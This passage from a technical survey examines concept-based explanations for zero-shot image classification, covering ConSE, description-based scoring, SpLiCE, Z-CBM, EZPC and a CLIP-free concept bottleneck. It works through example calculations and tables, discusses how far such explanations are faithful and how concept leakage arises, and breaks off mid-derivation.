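Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, described images as mixtures of words eight years before CLIP. Their method, ConSE, combines an ordinary network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes with word vectors that a separate language model learned from Wikipedia. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. For an image x, ConSE takes the T classes with the highest probabilities and averages the vectors s of their names, weighted by probability:

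f(x) = Σₜ p(yₜ | x) s(yₜ) / Σₜ p(yₜ | x)

ConSE then returns the unseen class whose name has the vector with the highest cosine similarity to f(x). If the network gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for lion and 0.4 for tiger, f(x) is 0.6 s(lion) + 0.4 s(tiger). The vector for "liger", a cross between the two, probably lies between s(lion) and s(tiger), so ConSE can return "liger" without any training on ligers.

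ConSE was right for 9.4% of the images when it chose among 1,589 unseen classes closely related to the training classes. An earlier method, which retrained the network to output word vectors, was right for 6.0%. Mixing contributed little, because ConSE still scored 9.3% when it used only the single most probable class. When Norouzi and colleagues added the 1,000 training classes to the possible answers, accuracy on the same images fell to 0.3%. The formula makes this drop almost inevitable, because if the network is nearly certain that an okapi is a zebra, f(x) is almost exactly the vector for "zebra", which makes "zebra" the closest name.

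ConSE's explanations are readable but give little detail. A mixture of 60% lion and 40% tiger shows which animals a picture resembles, but not which features it shares with them.

### Scoring a class by its description

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, did use features, and attached them to the classes instead of the image. They asked GPT-3 for useful features for distinguishing each class in a photo. The score of class c is then the average match between the image and the descriptors on the class's list D(c):

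s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x)

The sum runs over the descriptors d on the list, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between the image and the descriptor. Because the formula takes an average, an image of a hen can still be classified correctly if the feet are out of the picture, and classes can have lists of different lengths. A user can read the individual similarities for the chosen class and the rejected ones. In one example, plain CLIP classified an airliner as an albatross. The new method classified it correctly, and its scores showed that the image matched the albatross descriptors poorly.

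To add a class, one only has to ask GPT-3 to describe it. Menon and Vondrick tested this with the word game Wordle and the Ever Given, the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, both of which became famous only after CLIP was trained. They mixed a few pictures of each into ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and searched for them. Using the descriptions, CLIP found all of them within the top ten results. When it used only the names, it found no pictures of Wordle and one of the ship, which had its name written on it.

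For ordinary classes, every descriptor also contains the class name, as in "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". Menon and Vondrick included the name because descriptions are often relative: a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. But this weakens the explanation, since a high score for the phrase may come from the word "lion" and owe nothing to the fur. The average doesn't create a bottleneck either. For n descriptors with text embeddings t₁ to tₙ,

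(1/n) Σ v · tᵢ = v · ((1/n) Σ tᵢ)

so the method is equivalent to CLIP with a different text vector for each class, much like averaging over Radford and colleagues' 80 templates. It raised accuracy on ImageNet by 3 to 5 percentage points, but that gain alone doesn't show that the content of the descriptors was responsible. The Wordle test is better evidence, because the name was useless there.

GPT-3 also writes its lists without access to the images. For ImageNet's class "Vespa", which contains scooters, it described a wasp, because "vespa" means "wasp" in Italian. For jackfruit, it listed taste and smell among the features.

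### SpLiCE: a short list of words for each image

SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, describes an image without needing class names. It looks for a few words whose embeddings have a weighted sum close to the image's embedding.

This works only if CLIP's embeddings are roughly additive. Bhalla and colleagues tested that by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank one. For ImageNet photographs, the best approximation to the combined picture's embedding was about 0.48 times the first picture's embedding plus 0.45 times the second's, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding. When they joined two captions into one text, the cosine similarity was 0.88. The embeddings are therefore approximately additive, more so for text than for images.

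The vocabulary comes from captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. It consists of the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after removing offensive content and near-duplicates. Unlike the GPT-3 lists, it doesn't depend on the classes of any particular dataset. Replacing it with a list written by a language model worsened accuracy and the reconstruction of the embeddings.

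CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in different regions, so they need adjusting first. Two random photographs have an average similarity of about 0.3, and so do two random captions, but a random photograph and a random caption have a similarity near zero. The photographs thus form one cone and the texts another, and a sum of text vectors with positive weights cannot leave the text cone. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, then rescales the results to length one. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding, they got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which suggests that the subtraction removes little besides the fact that the input is a photograph.

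Let z be the adjusted image embedding and C the matrix whose columns are the adjusted concept embeddings. SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

‖C w − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

The first term measures how far the mixture is from the image, and the second is the same kind of penalty that Label-free CBM uses to keep most weights at zero. This is sparse regression (the lasso) with no negative weights allowed. To classify the image, SpLiCE adds the average image embedding back to C w, rescales the result and compares it with the class names.

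Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most concepts, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite. Even real antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Across 71 pairs, their average similarity was 0.72 before the adjustment. Allowing negative weights improved the reconstruction slightly but made the selected words agree less with human captions.

Most of the experiments use between 5 and 20 words per image. With 20 to 35 words, zero-shot accuracy was within a percentage point of CLIP's on two of four additional datasets. It was four points lower on one of the other two and nine points lower on the other. With 512 words, the number of entries in the embedding, SpLiCE matched CLIP on ImageNet.

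The rebuilt embeddings work much better for classification than as copies of the originals. Their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of mixtures of random vectors, which classified far worse. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing information is mostly non-semantic, such as lighting or camera position. But some of it also distinguishes classes. ImageNet contains many animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't easily describe, and accuracy rose considerably when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. The explanation for classifying an image as a red-breasted merganser can then be "red-breasted merganser", which is accurate but doesn't show why the image was classified that way.

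Lists without the exact class name can come close to this too. For curly-coated retrievers, SpLiCE's main concepts were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues point out that these describe the breed well, since it is a black retriever with a poodle's coat. But the list conveys the curly coat only by naming another breed that has one, much as ConSE describes a liger through lions and tigers.

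SpLiCE can also summarise a whole dataset. In CIFAR-100, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the only clothing concepts in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures of women showed them in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. Summarising a dataset this way doesn't require a zero-shot classifier. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats SpLiCE as primarily a method of interpretation.

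### Z-CBM: five million phrases and no training

Z-CBM, the method of Yamaguchi and colleagues, is meant as a classifier from the start. To cover images of any kind, they extracted about 20 million noun phrases from the captions in four image collections and filtered them down to about 5 million, with rules based on those of Label-free CBM. Fitting weights for all of these phrases to every image would be impractical, so Z-CBM first narrows down the candidates:

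1. Retrieval: CLIP computes the image embedding v, and a search finds the 2,048 phrases whose text embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with v.
2. Regression: with these text embeddings as the columns of a matrix F, the lasso finds the weights w that minimise ‖v − F w‖² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.
3. Classification: the answer is the class name whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the rebuilt vector F w.

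Only the third step uses class names. To add the okapi, a user has CLIP embed "a photo of an okapi" and compares that embedding with the same rebuilt vector. The retrieval and regression steps don't change, and the user doesn't have to collect photographs.

There is still a label classifier in this procedure, but the text encoder supplies its weights. For a class y with text embedding t, and phrases with embeddings c₁, c₂ and so on,

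(F w) · t = Σⱼ wⱼ (cⱼ · t)

Each phrase's contribution to a class's score is its weight in the image multiplied by its similarity to the class name. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of F w, but this doesn't change the ranking of the classes. The similarity between "striped legs" and "okapi" replaces the entry that a person once wrote in an attribute table. If the text encoder hasn't learned to associate the two, Z-CBM can describe an okapi accurately and still misclassify it.

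The same formula holds for SpLiCE, with one extra term. SpLiCE adds the average image embedding back before it classifies, so each class's score also includes a contribution from that average, which doesn't come from any of the listed words.

The penalty in the second step is essential for readable explanations. The CLIP model in these experiments has embeddings with 512 entries, so 2,048 phrases can usually reproduce an embedding exactly in infinitely many ways. The nearest phrases also tend to repeat one another. Yamaguchi and colleagues used SigLIP, another image-text model, to measure how similar the ten most important concepts for an image were to each other. The average similarity was 0.7425 with plain regression, which has no penalty, and 0.5552 with the lasso.

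Their example is a photograph of a West Highland white terrier wearing clothes:

| | Plain regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Top concepts | wheaten terrier mix, white wheaten dog, dog costume, dog coat, animal coat | NOT maltese dog terrier, beige blanket coat, white wheaten dog, modern sofa, cosy doggy jumper |
| Answer | Sealyham terrier | West Highland white terrier |

The lasso's list covers more of the scene and leads to the right breed. Its first entry has a negative weight, which Z-CBM allows and marks with "NOT". This entry is hard to interpret because it lowers the score of every class whose name is close to "maltese dog terrier", and those classes may well include the correct one, another small white dog.

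The displayed lists are also shorter than the ones Z-CBM uses. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose λ = 0.00001 with the aim of keeping a non-zero weight for more than 10% of the retrieved phrases, or more than 200 per image. The example shows five phrases, and the overlap comparison considers ten.

A larger concept bank improves the descriptions more than the classification accuracy. Going from 45,000 phrases to 5 million raised the match between images and their top concepts, as measured by SigLIP, from 0.55 to 0.65, but ImageNet accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 62.7%. That is slightly above plain CLIP's accuracy, although Ozdemir and colleagues found Z-CBM less accurate than CLIP on all five of their datasets.

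### How a shorter explanation can change the answer

A small example shows how the penalty affects a prediction. A photograph has the embedding v = (0.8, 0.6), and the concept bank contains stripes (1, 0) and hooves (0, 1). The class name zebra has the embedding (0.707, 0.707), and tiger has (1, 0). CLIP compares the photograph directly with both names and gets similarities of 0.99 for zebra and 0.80 for tiger.

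With a for the weight on stripes and b for the weight on hooves, the regression minimises

(0.8 − a)² + (0.6 − b)² + λ(a + b)

where neither weight may be negative. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives −2(0.8 − a) + λ = 0, so a = 0.8 − λ/2. In the same way, b = 0.6 − λ/2. If either result is below zero, the weight is zero. Four values of λ give these results:

| λ | Stripes | Hooves | Similarity with zebra | Similarity with tiger | Answer |
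|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.80 | Zebra |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.83 | Zebra |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.95 | Tiger |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | Tiger |

At λ = 1.2, only "stripes" remains in the explanation. The photograph does show stripes, but without "hooves" the explanation fits a tiger better, so the answer is wrong.

The answer has already changed at λ = 1.0, when both concepts are still on the list. The penalty takes the same amount off each weight, which reduces the smaller weight by a larger proportion. The weight of hooves falls from three quarters of the weight of stripes to one third. Using the lasso only to select the concepts, then fitting their weights again without the penalty, would restore the weights to 0.8 and 0.6 at λ = 1.0 and change the answer back to zebra. It wouldn't help at λ = 1.2, where the lasso no longer selects hooves.

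The developer therefore has to choose which prediction to show. If the system returns the answer from the rebuilt vector, the listed weights produce that answer, but it may differ from CLIP's. If the system returns CLIP's own answer and shows the concepts beside it, it keeps CLIP's accuracy, but the concepts may support another class. In the example, the user would read "zebra, because of stripes" when the stripes alone suggest a tiger. Bhalla and colleagues propose SpLiCE for both uses.

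In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) measured how well SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings preserve CLIP's predictions on ImageNet and got a score of only 51%. This makes the rebuilt embeddings a poor basis for explaining why CLIP itself gave an answer.

Peirone and colleagues also object to solving a separate problem for each image, because nothing then ensures that similar images are described with the same words. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the main activity in a video, such as cooking or sports, from the concept weights alone. The classifiers needed about 633 concepts with SpLiCE's weights and about 28 with weights from the researchers' own method, which learns one mapping for all inputs. Their mean average precision was lower with the new method, at 72.5 against 86.1 for SpLiCE. Even if the list for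 each image is short, the lists can be hard to use across a whole collection.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a good list of concepts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which uses a similar procedure to describe directions in CLIP's weights, warns that choosing concepts only to reduce the reconstruction error can produce an incoherent set. It adds a term that favours concepts related to those already chosen. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead count similarity among the top concepts as a fault. For the terrier, the first approach would favour several phrases about white dogs, and the second would favour one such phrase along with the sofa and the jumper. Neither the reconstruction error nor the class label shows which list is better. Either way, these methods must solve a new regression for every image, and in Z-CBM that step takes up most of the running time.

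## Learning one fixed map from embeddings to concepts

SpLiCE and Z-CBM solve a new regression for every image. EZPC, the method Ozdemir and colleagues present in "Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts", instead learns a single matrix in advance and uses it to turn any CLIP embedding into a list of concept scores. Every image is therefore scored on the same phrases in the same way, which addresses the objection by Peirone and colleagues that separate regressions can describe similar images in different words.

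### How EZPC scores an image and a class

The matrix A has one row per entry of the embedding and one column per concept. EZPC applies it to images and class names alike. For an image embedding v and the text embedding t of a class name, both written as rows of length one, the concept scores are

c(image) = v A and c(class) = t A

Each score is the dot product of the embedding with one column of A. Multiplying the two scores for each concept and adding up the products gives the class's total:

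Σⱼ (v · aⱼ)(t · aⱼ)

where aⱼ is column j. The class with the highest total is the answer, and each product is one concept's contribution to it.

The scores t A serve as a row in an attribute table. To add the okapi, a user embeds its name with CLIP and multiplies the result by A. Adding a concept takes more work, because a new column changes the totals of all classes and A must be retrained. SpLiCE and Z-CBM accept new phrases without training.

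Since every contribution is a product, a phrase closely linked to the class can rank high even if the image shows little sign of it. For one photograph that EZPC classified as "sea", the third-largest contribution came from "a hammock", which isn't in the picture. Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledge that some of the top concepts reflect associations with the class rather than the content of the image.

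Training starts with A equal to Φ, the matrix whose columns are CLIP's text embeddings of the concept phrases. The phrases come from the GPT-3 lists of Label-free CBM, which contain 4,751 phrases for ImageNet. Training then minimises L_match + λ L_recon, where

L_match = (1/dm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Φᵢⱼ)²

L_recon = (1/B) Σᵢ KL( softmax(vᵢ A (T A)ᵀ) ‖ softmax(vᵢ Tᵀ) )

Here d is the number of entries in an embedding, m the number of concepts and B the number of images in a batch. The rows of T are the text embeddings of the seen class names. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The matching loss keeps each column close to the embedding of the phrase it is named after, and the reconstruction loss keeps EZPC's class probabilities close to CLIP's.

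The softmax in this formula has no temperature, so similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The targets are therefore nearly even, and A has to reproduce small differences among all the classes, not only identify the most probable one.

Training requires photographs of the seen classes and the classes' names, but no concept labels. The formulas don't contain a class label for each photograph either, because CLIP supplies the target probabilities. The 10,000 training steps adjust only A. CLIP's encoders stay frozen, so all embeddings can be computed once.

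### Why the names depend on the matching loss

In matrix form, a class's total is

(v A)(t A)ᵀ = v A Aᵀ tᵀ

CLIP's own score is v tᵀ, so EZPC would reproduce CLIP exactly if A Aᵀ were the identity matrix. Its predictions depend on A only through A Aᵀ. Now let P be a matrix that shuffles the columns of A. Such a matrix satisfies P Pᵀ = I, and therefore

(A P)(A P)ᵀ = A P Pᵀ Aᵀ = A Aᵀ

Someone could reassign all 4,751 concept names at random, and EZPC would still give the same answer for every photograph and every class name. The same holds if a rotation mixes the columns. The two-concept example from the discussion of SpLiCE shows both cases. The photograph has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), "zebra" has (0.707, 0.707) and "tiger" has (1, 0):

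| Column named "stripes" | Column named "hooves" | Zebra (stripes + hooves) | Tiger (stripes + hooves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.57 + 0.42 = 0.99 | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.42 + 0.57 = 0.99 | 0 + 0.80 = 0.80 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | (−0.707, 0.707) | 0.99 + 0 = 0.99 | 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 |

With the columns swapped, hooves become the main reason for "zebra" and the only reason for "tiger". After the rotation, stripes make up all of the zebra's total. The 0.10 for the tiger's hooves in the last row is the product of two negative scores, −0.14 and −0.71, so a concept that fits neither the image nor the class can count in favour of the answer.

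The reconstruction loss is the same for all three rows, so only the matching loss ties a column to its name. Starting from Φ matches every column to its concept at first, but the reconstruction loss doesn't keep them matched. Unlike human concept labels, which tie a unit to photographs, the matching loss compares each column only with a text embedding. If CLIP's embedding of "hoofed" detects hooves poorly, the matching loss preserves that fault.

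### What each loss contributes

Ozdemir and colleagues trained A with and without each loss. The table gives the harmonic mean H for the generalised test on ImageNet-100, with 80 seen and 20 unseen classes.

| Training of A | H |
|---|---|
| None (A = Φ) | 0.0 |
| Matching loss only | 0.0 |
| Reconstruction loss only | 0.693 |
| Both losses, λ = 1 | 0.682 |
| CLIP itself, for comparison | 0.693 |

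The second row has to equal the first, because the matching loss is already zero when A equals Φ. The zero in the first row is more surprising, because CLIP's text embeddings of the phrases seem like the natural choice for A. With them, the classifier's accuracy on seen classes was 0.013, about one in 80, which is what it would score by giving the same seen class for every image.

Ozdemir and colleagues explain that the raw embeddings don't form a basis that can reconstruct CLIP's similarities. A more specific reason may be that the embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 between pairs of phrases. This is an inference, but a small calculation shows how it could work.

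Take the photograph from the introduction, with the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and the class names "zebra" (0.8, 0.6) and "tiger" (1, 0). CLIP scores them 0.96 and 0.60. Let the two concept phrases be (0.92, 0.39) and (0.92, −0.39), which have a cosine similarity of 0.69. With these as the columns of A, the first coordinate's product counts 2 × 0.92² = 1.693 times and the second coordinate's only 2 × 0.39² = 0.304 times. The totals become

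zebra: 1.693 × 0.48 + 0.304 × 0.48 = 0.96

tiger: 1.693 × 0.60 + 0.304 × 0 = 1.02

The answer changes to tiger because "tiger" lies closer to the direction that the phrases share. The effect is much larger with 4,751 phrases. The CLIP model in this test has embeddings with 1,024 entries. The phrases multiply the similarity between an image and a class name by about 3,300 (4,751 × 0.69) along the shared direction, but by an average of only 1.4 along the other 1,023 directions. For almost any photograph, the model could then choose the class whose name lies furthest along the shared direction.

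But overlap can't be the full explanation, because the trained columns overlap slightly more than the original phrases, with an average similarity of 0.75. Training evidently didn't remove the shared direction. It may have rotated that direction so that all class names have about the same value along it, which would add the same amount to every total and leave the ranking unchanged.

The number λ sets the weight of the reconstruction loss, so a large λ loosens the link between columns and names. (In Koh and colleagues' joint training, λ had the opposite role, since it multiplied the concept loss.) The harmonic mean rises quickly with λ and then levels off:

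| λ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.358 | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.695 | 0.692 | 0.694 |

EZPC is as accurate as CLIP when λ is 10 or higher, but its explanations get worse. For a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, the four largest contributions at λ = 1 came from "a vibrant blue color", "a blue body", "a small songbird" and "a blue or denim color". At λ = 100, "a whiptail lizard" came first, and the top ten also included "a radiator cap", "a large crane on deck" and "a corset".

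This comparison of explanations rests on a single photograph, and a count over many images would be better evidence. Still, the algebra gives a reason to expect the names to drift when the matching loss has little weight. Even the better list has "a loud, cuckoo-like call" as its fifth entry, which no photograph can show. Accuracy alone would favour a λ of 10 or more, so choosing λ means judging how the explanations read. Ozdemir and colleagues use 1 for most datasets and 5 for birds and scenes.

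EZPC also needs a long list of concepts. They trained it on random parts of the ImageNet list, with three runs for each size below the full list:

| Number of concepts | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,751 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.558 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.682 |

The embeddings of 100 class names span at most 100 directions, so 250 columns could reproduce CLIP's scores for those classes if training could place the columns freely. Accuracy probably falls because the matching loss keeps each column close to its phrase, and a short list has fewer phrases to combine.

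A user sees only the ten largest contributions, which add up to 0.24 for the indigo bunting at λ = 1. In the median ImageNet-100 image, about 190 concepts contribute more than 0.01 each, or at least 1.9 in total, so the top ten probably cover a small part of the evidence. Ozdemir and colleagues argue that EZPC doesn't need sparsity because a ranking of the concepts is enough. A ranking identifies the largest contributions, but readers can't work out the answer from it the way they can from SpLiCE's complete list of weights.

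### Time per image

EZPC's clearest advantage over SpLiCE and Z-CBM is speed. Ozdemir and colleagues timed all three on the ImageNet-100 validation images with the same Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The figures are median milliseconds per image.

| Method | Concept step alone | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | – | 5.77 |
| EZPC | 0.0006 | 5.90 |
| SpLiCE | 4.50 | 338.51 |
| Z-CBM | 97.55 | 542.34 |

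The difference in speed between CLIP and EZPC is no larger than the variation between measurements. At these rates, processing a million photographs would take about 1.6 hours with either, 94 hours with SpLiCE and 151 hours with Z-CBM.

The total times reported for the slower methods, however, are much longer than the sum of their parts. The total is supposed to include only CLIP's encoding and the concept step. For SpLiCE, these take 5.77 and 4.50 milliseconds, or about 10 together, but the reported total is 339. For Z-CBM, they add up to about 103 milliseconds, but the reported total is 542. Most of the time must go to something else, perhaps the way the published code handles single images, so the concept step alone is a better basis for comparing the methods. By that measure, EZPC is still thousands of times faster than SpLiCE, but a well-written version of SpLiCE might take less than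 twice as long as CLIP in total. EZPC also needs a training run beforehand, which the table leaves out.

### Concepts for a classifier that isn't CLIP

Some organisations already have an accurate classifier and want readable reasons for its decisions. Label-free CBM would give them concept scores that imitate CLIP's, including faults such as its tendency to be misled by words written in an image. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis connect the classifier to text without using CLIP.

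They keep the classifier frozen and add an ordinary text encoder, MiniLM, which learned from more than a billion pairs of texts and no images. Between the two they train a small network that maps the classifier's internal features for an image to a vector f̃ in the text encoder's space. The text encoder also embeds a sentence such as "an image of a goldfish" for each class. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between f̃ and the sentence for class i, and oᵢ is the probability that the original classifier gives to that class, training minimises

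L = −Σᵢ oᵢ log( exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

As in EZPC, the training target is the probabilities produced by an already trained model. Training requires images and class names, but no concept or class labels. The original classifier did need class labels, and the ones in the main tests had been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

The method relies on the way text embeddings place related words near one another. "Goldfish" lies near "fins", "freshwater" and "orange", so an image that the new network places near "goldfish" should also score highly for those words. Let C be the matrix with one row for the embedding of each concept word, and U the matrix with one row for each class sentence. The image's concept scores are f̃ Cᵀ, the weights that connect concepts to classes are C Uᵀ, and the class totals are

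f̃ Cᵀ C Uᵀ

The weight between "fins" and "goldfish" is the similarity of the two texts, so the label classifier needs no training. The formula has the same form as EZPC's v A Aᵀ tᵀ, with Cᵀ in place of A.

EZPC failed completely when its matrix held untrained text embeddings, but such embeddings work well here, possibly because MiniLM's word embeddings share less of a common direction than CLIP's. Comparing their average similarities would test this.

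The concept list contains the 20,000 most common English words. For each class, the researchers remove the class name, its synonyms, its parent categories and related species, so that the model can't explain "tiger shark" by "shark" or "fish". They applied the method to 40 classifiers. This is the accuracy on ImageNet for six of them:

| Classifier | Original | After mapping to the text space | With 20,000 concepts |
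|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 75.80% | 73.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.14% | 77.04% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.07% | 80.70% | 79.3% |
| Swin-Base | 83.58% | 83.22% | 82.2% |
| DINOv2-B | 84.22% | 84.40% | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.50% | 87.34% | 86.4% |

Mapping to the text space lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on average across the classifiers. The concept step lowers accuracy for these six by another one to two points.

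Sammani and colleagues conclude that their models outperform concept bottleneck models built on CLIP, even those whose label classifiers were trained on labelled images. Their best models do exceed 79.5%, the highest accuracy of a CLIP-based model in their comparison. But the backbones differ, and the classifiers they converted had already learned ImageNet's classes from labels. When both use a ViT-B/16, their model reaches 79.3% and the best CLIP-based model 79.5%. For ResNet-50, Label-free CBM is a closer comparison because it started from a network of the same accuracy. It kept 74.09% with all weights allowed, about the same as the 73.9% of Sammani and colleagues' model, but it used a trained label classifier.

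Accuracy is again a weak test of the concepts. Four different text encoders gave ResNet-50 almost identical accuracy after the mapping (75.73% to 75.80%), although the encoders may associate different words with each class. The failure cases in the paper are more informative. For "drake", a male duck, the concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word with the musician Drake. For the African grey, a parrot, they included "Tanzania" and "purple". Photographs of ducks have no visual connection to Rihanna, so these scores must come from the class name. "Fins" might score highly for a goldfish for the same reason, whether or not the classifier responds to fins.

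Sammani and colleagues reply that "duck" was still among the top concepts for the drake, that the wrong associations made up only about 0.01% of the total score, and that a concept list written for ImageNet reduces the problem. Such a list lowers ViT-B/16's accuracy from 79.3% to 76.4%, though it is also much shorter. They also cite a picture of a dumbbell whose top concept was "lift arm on the side". Earlier research had found that ImageNet classifiers associate dumbbells with the arms that lift them, so the concept may reflect a real bias in the classifier. But a text encoder would probably link dumbbells with lifting too, so the example doesn't show whether the association came from the classifier or the text encoder.

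The problem may be worse for classifiers with few classes. The method reached 94.2% on satellite images in ten classes, but ten class sentences span at most ten of the 384 directions in MiniLM's space. The training loss barely constrains where an image lies in the other directions, and most concept words will depend on those too.

### Classes that the original classifier lacks

In principle, the formula works for any class name. A user could embed "an image of an okapi", add the embedding to U as another row and compute its total, even though okapi isn't an ImageNet class. The paper offers little evidence on how well this would work. Its only classification test with new class names uses 140 ImageNet photographs of birds, half labelled "waterbird" and half "landbird". Five converted classifiers got between 52.9% and 54.3% right, where guessing would give 50%.

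Sammani and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a reliance on water and land backgrounds. A failure to connect images to new names could explain the result equally well. The experiment also doesn't test recognition of unseen kinds of object, because ImageNet's classes already cover the birds in the photographs.

Captions provide somewhat better evidence. The researchers had a language model write captions that match f̃ for images of everyday scenes, which include things that ImageNet has no class for, such as people. On CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, their best single classifier scored 17.9 and an earlier method based on CLIP scored 14.6. On BLEU-4, which counts matching word sequences, the earlier method scored higher, 2.6 to 1.6. The mapping therefore seems to carry some information beyond the class names, but caption scores don't measure how often it would choose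 "okapi" over "zebra".

The method is likely to favour known classes, as ConSE did, because training places each image near the names of the classes to which the original classifier gives the highest probabilities.

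## Do the named concepts describe what the model uses?

The explanation "zebra, because of stripes" is true only if the score named "stripes" measures stripes and affects the answer. A model can meet one condition and fail the other. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, found both failures while building a system that grades pain in sheep from their faces. In their first design, the model drew on text embeddings of clinical descriptions, such as one about ears turned backward, for each part of the face. Deleting a whole description changed the model's output by only about 0.0001, even though the attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each description, looked sensible. The description with the most attention matched the predicted pain level for 32.6% of face parts, about what guessing among three levels would give.

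The researchers then built a concept bottleneck, whose classifier grades pain using only scores for the clinical signs. This made the grade depend on the scores, but didn't ensure that each score measured the sign it was named after. When they trained the scores on human labels for each part of the face, concept accuracy was 0.801. Without those labels it fell to 0.109, though the pain grades were as good as before.

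Removing a concept and checking whether the answer changes tests only whether the model uses that concept's score. To find out whether the score measures the concept it is named after, someone has to compare it with what the image shows.

### Leakage in models trained on human labels

Concept labels tie each score to its name, but the scores can still leak class information, because a score can take many values while a label often records only whether the concept is present.

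Suppose a knee model has a single concept, "bone spur", and radiologists find spurs in every knee of grade 2 or 3 and in no knee of grade 0 or 1. The presence of spurs can separate only these two groups. But a jointly trained model could return a concept score of 0.1 for grade 0, 0.3 for grade 1, 0.7 for grade 2 and 0.9 for grade 3. Rounded to 0 or 1, every score agrees with the radiologists, yet the classifier that predicts the grade from the unrounded score can recover it exactly. A person who reads the explanation would think bone spurs distinguished grade 2 from grade 3, when the model used something else in the x-ray.

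Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this with the knee data and the training settings of Koh and colleagues. For each of the ten concepts, they trained models with only that concept in the bottleneck. For comparison, they built a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the radiologists' label for that concept. The table gives the errors in the predicted grade.

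| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model grades knees almost as well with one concept as with ten. Using only its score for the tenth concept, its grading error is 0.44, compared with 0.80 using only the radiologists' label for that concept. The model's score must therefore contain much more information about the grade than the finding it is named after does.

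Sequential training also seems to leak a little in Margeloiu and colleagues' results, though they consider the other two schemes similar to the oracle. The sequential model has a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Its concept predictor isn't trained on class errors, so the extra information probably comes from the fine gradations of the scores. A higher score for "bone spur" might mean that the spur is easier to see, and easily visible spurs may go with worse arthritis. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, a 2021 paper by Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, likewise reports that the natural remedies for leakage don't fully work.

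Margeloiu and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much each attribute in the bird data contributes to the choice of species. They compared these contributions with those from the oracle, which uses the true attributes. The squared correlation was 0.24 for the joint model and 0.47 for the sequential one, so the joint model's contributions differ considerably from the oracle's.

They conclude that independent training may be the only scheme that gives a concept bottleneck model its intended properties. This scheme trains the label classifier on human concept labels, so the classifier never learns to exploit hidden detail in the concept scores. The higher error rate of Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model may partly result from preventing this leakage.

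Independent training does not ensure that the concept predictor uses the relevant part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird under both joint and independent training, and the maps for "leg color" did not highlight the leg. The researchers acknowledge that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to the task. Still, one would expect such maps from a network that recognises the species and infers its attributes, a shortcut that the species-level labels in this dataset allow.

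### More phrases than dimensions

With CLIP-based concept scores, information about the class can get through in a simpler way. Let v be an image embedding with d entries and T a matrix whose m rows are the text embeddings of the concept phrases. The concept scores are

s = T v

If the phrases point in d independent directions, which requires m to be at least d, then some matrix T⁺ satisfies T⁺T = I. The embedding can therefore be recovered exactly as v = T⁺s. For a class with any weight vector u,

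u · v = u · (T⁺s) = (T⁺ᵀu) · s

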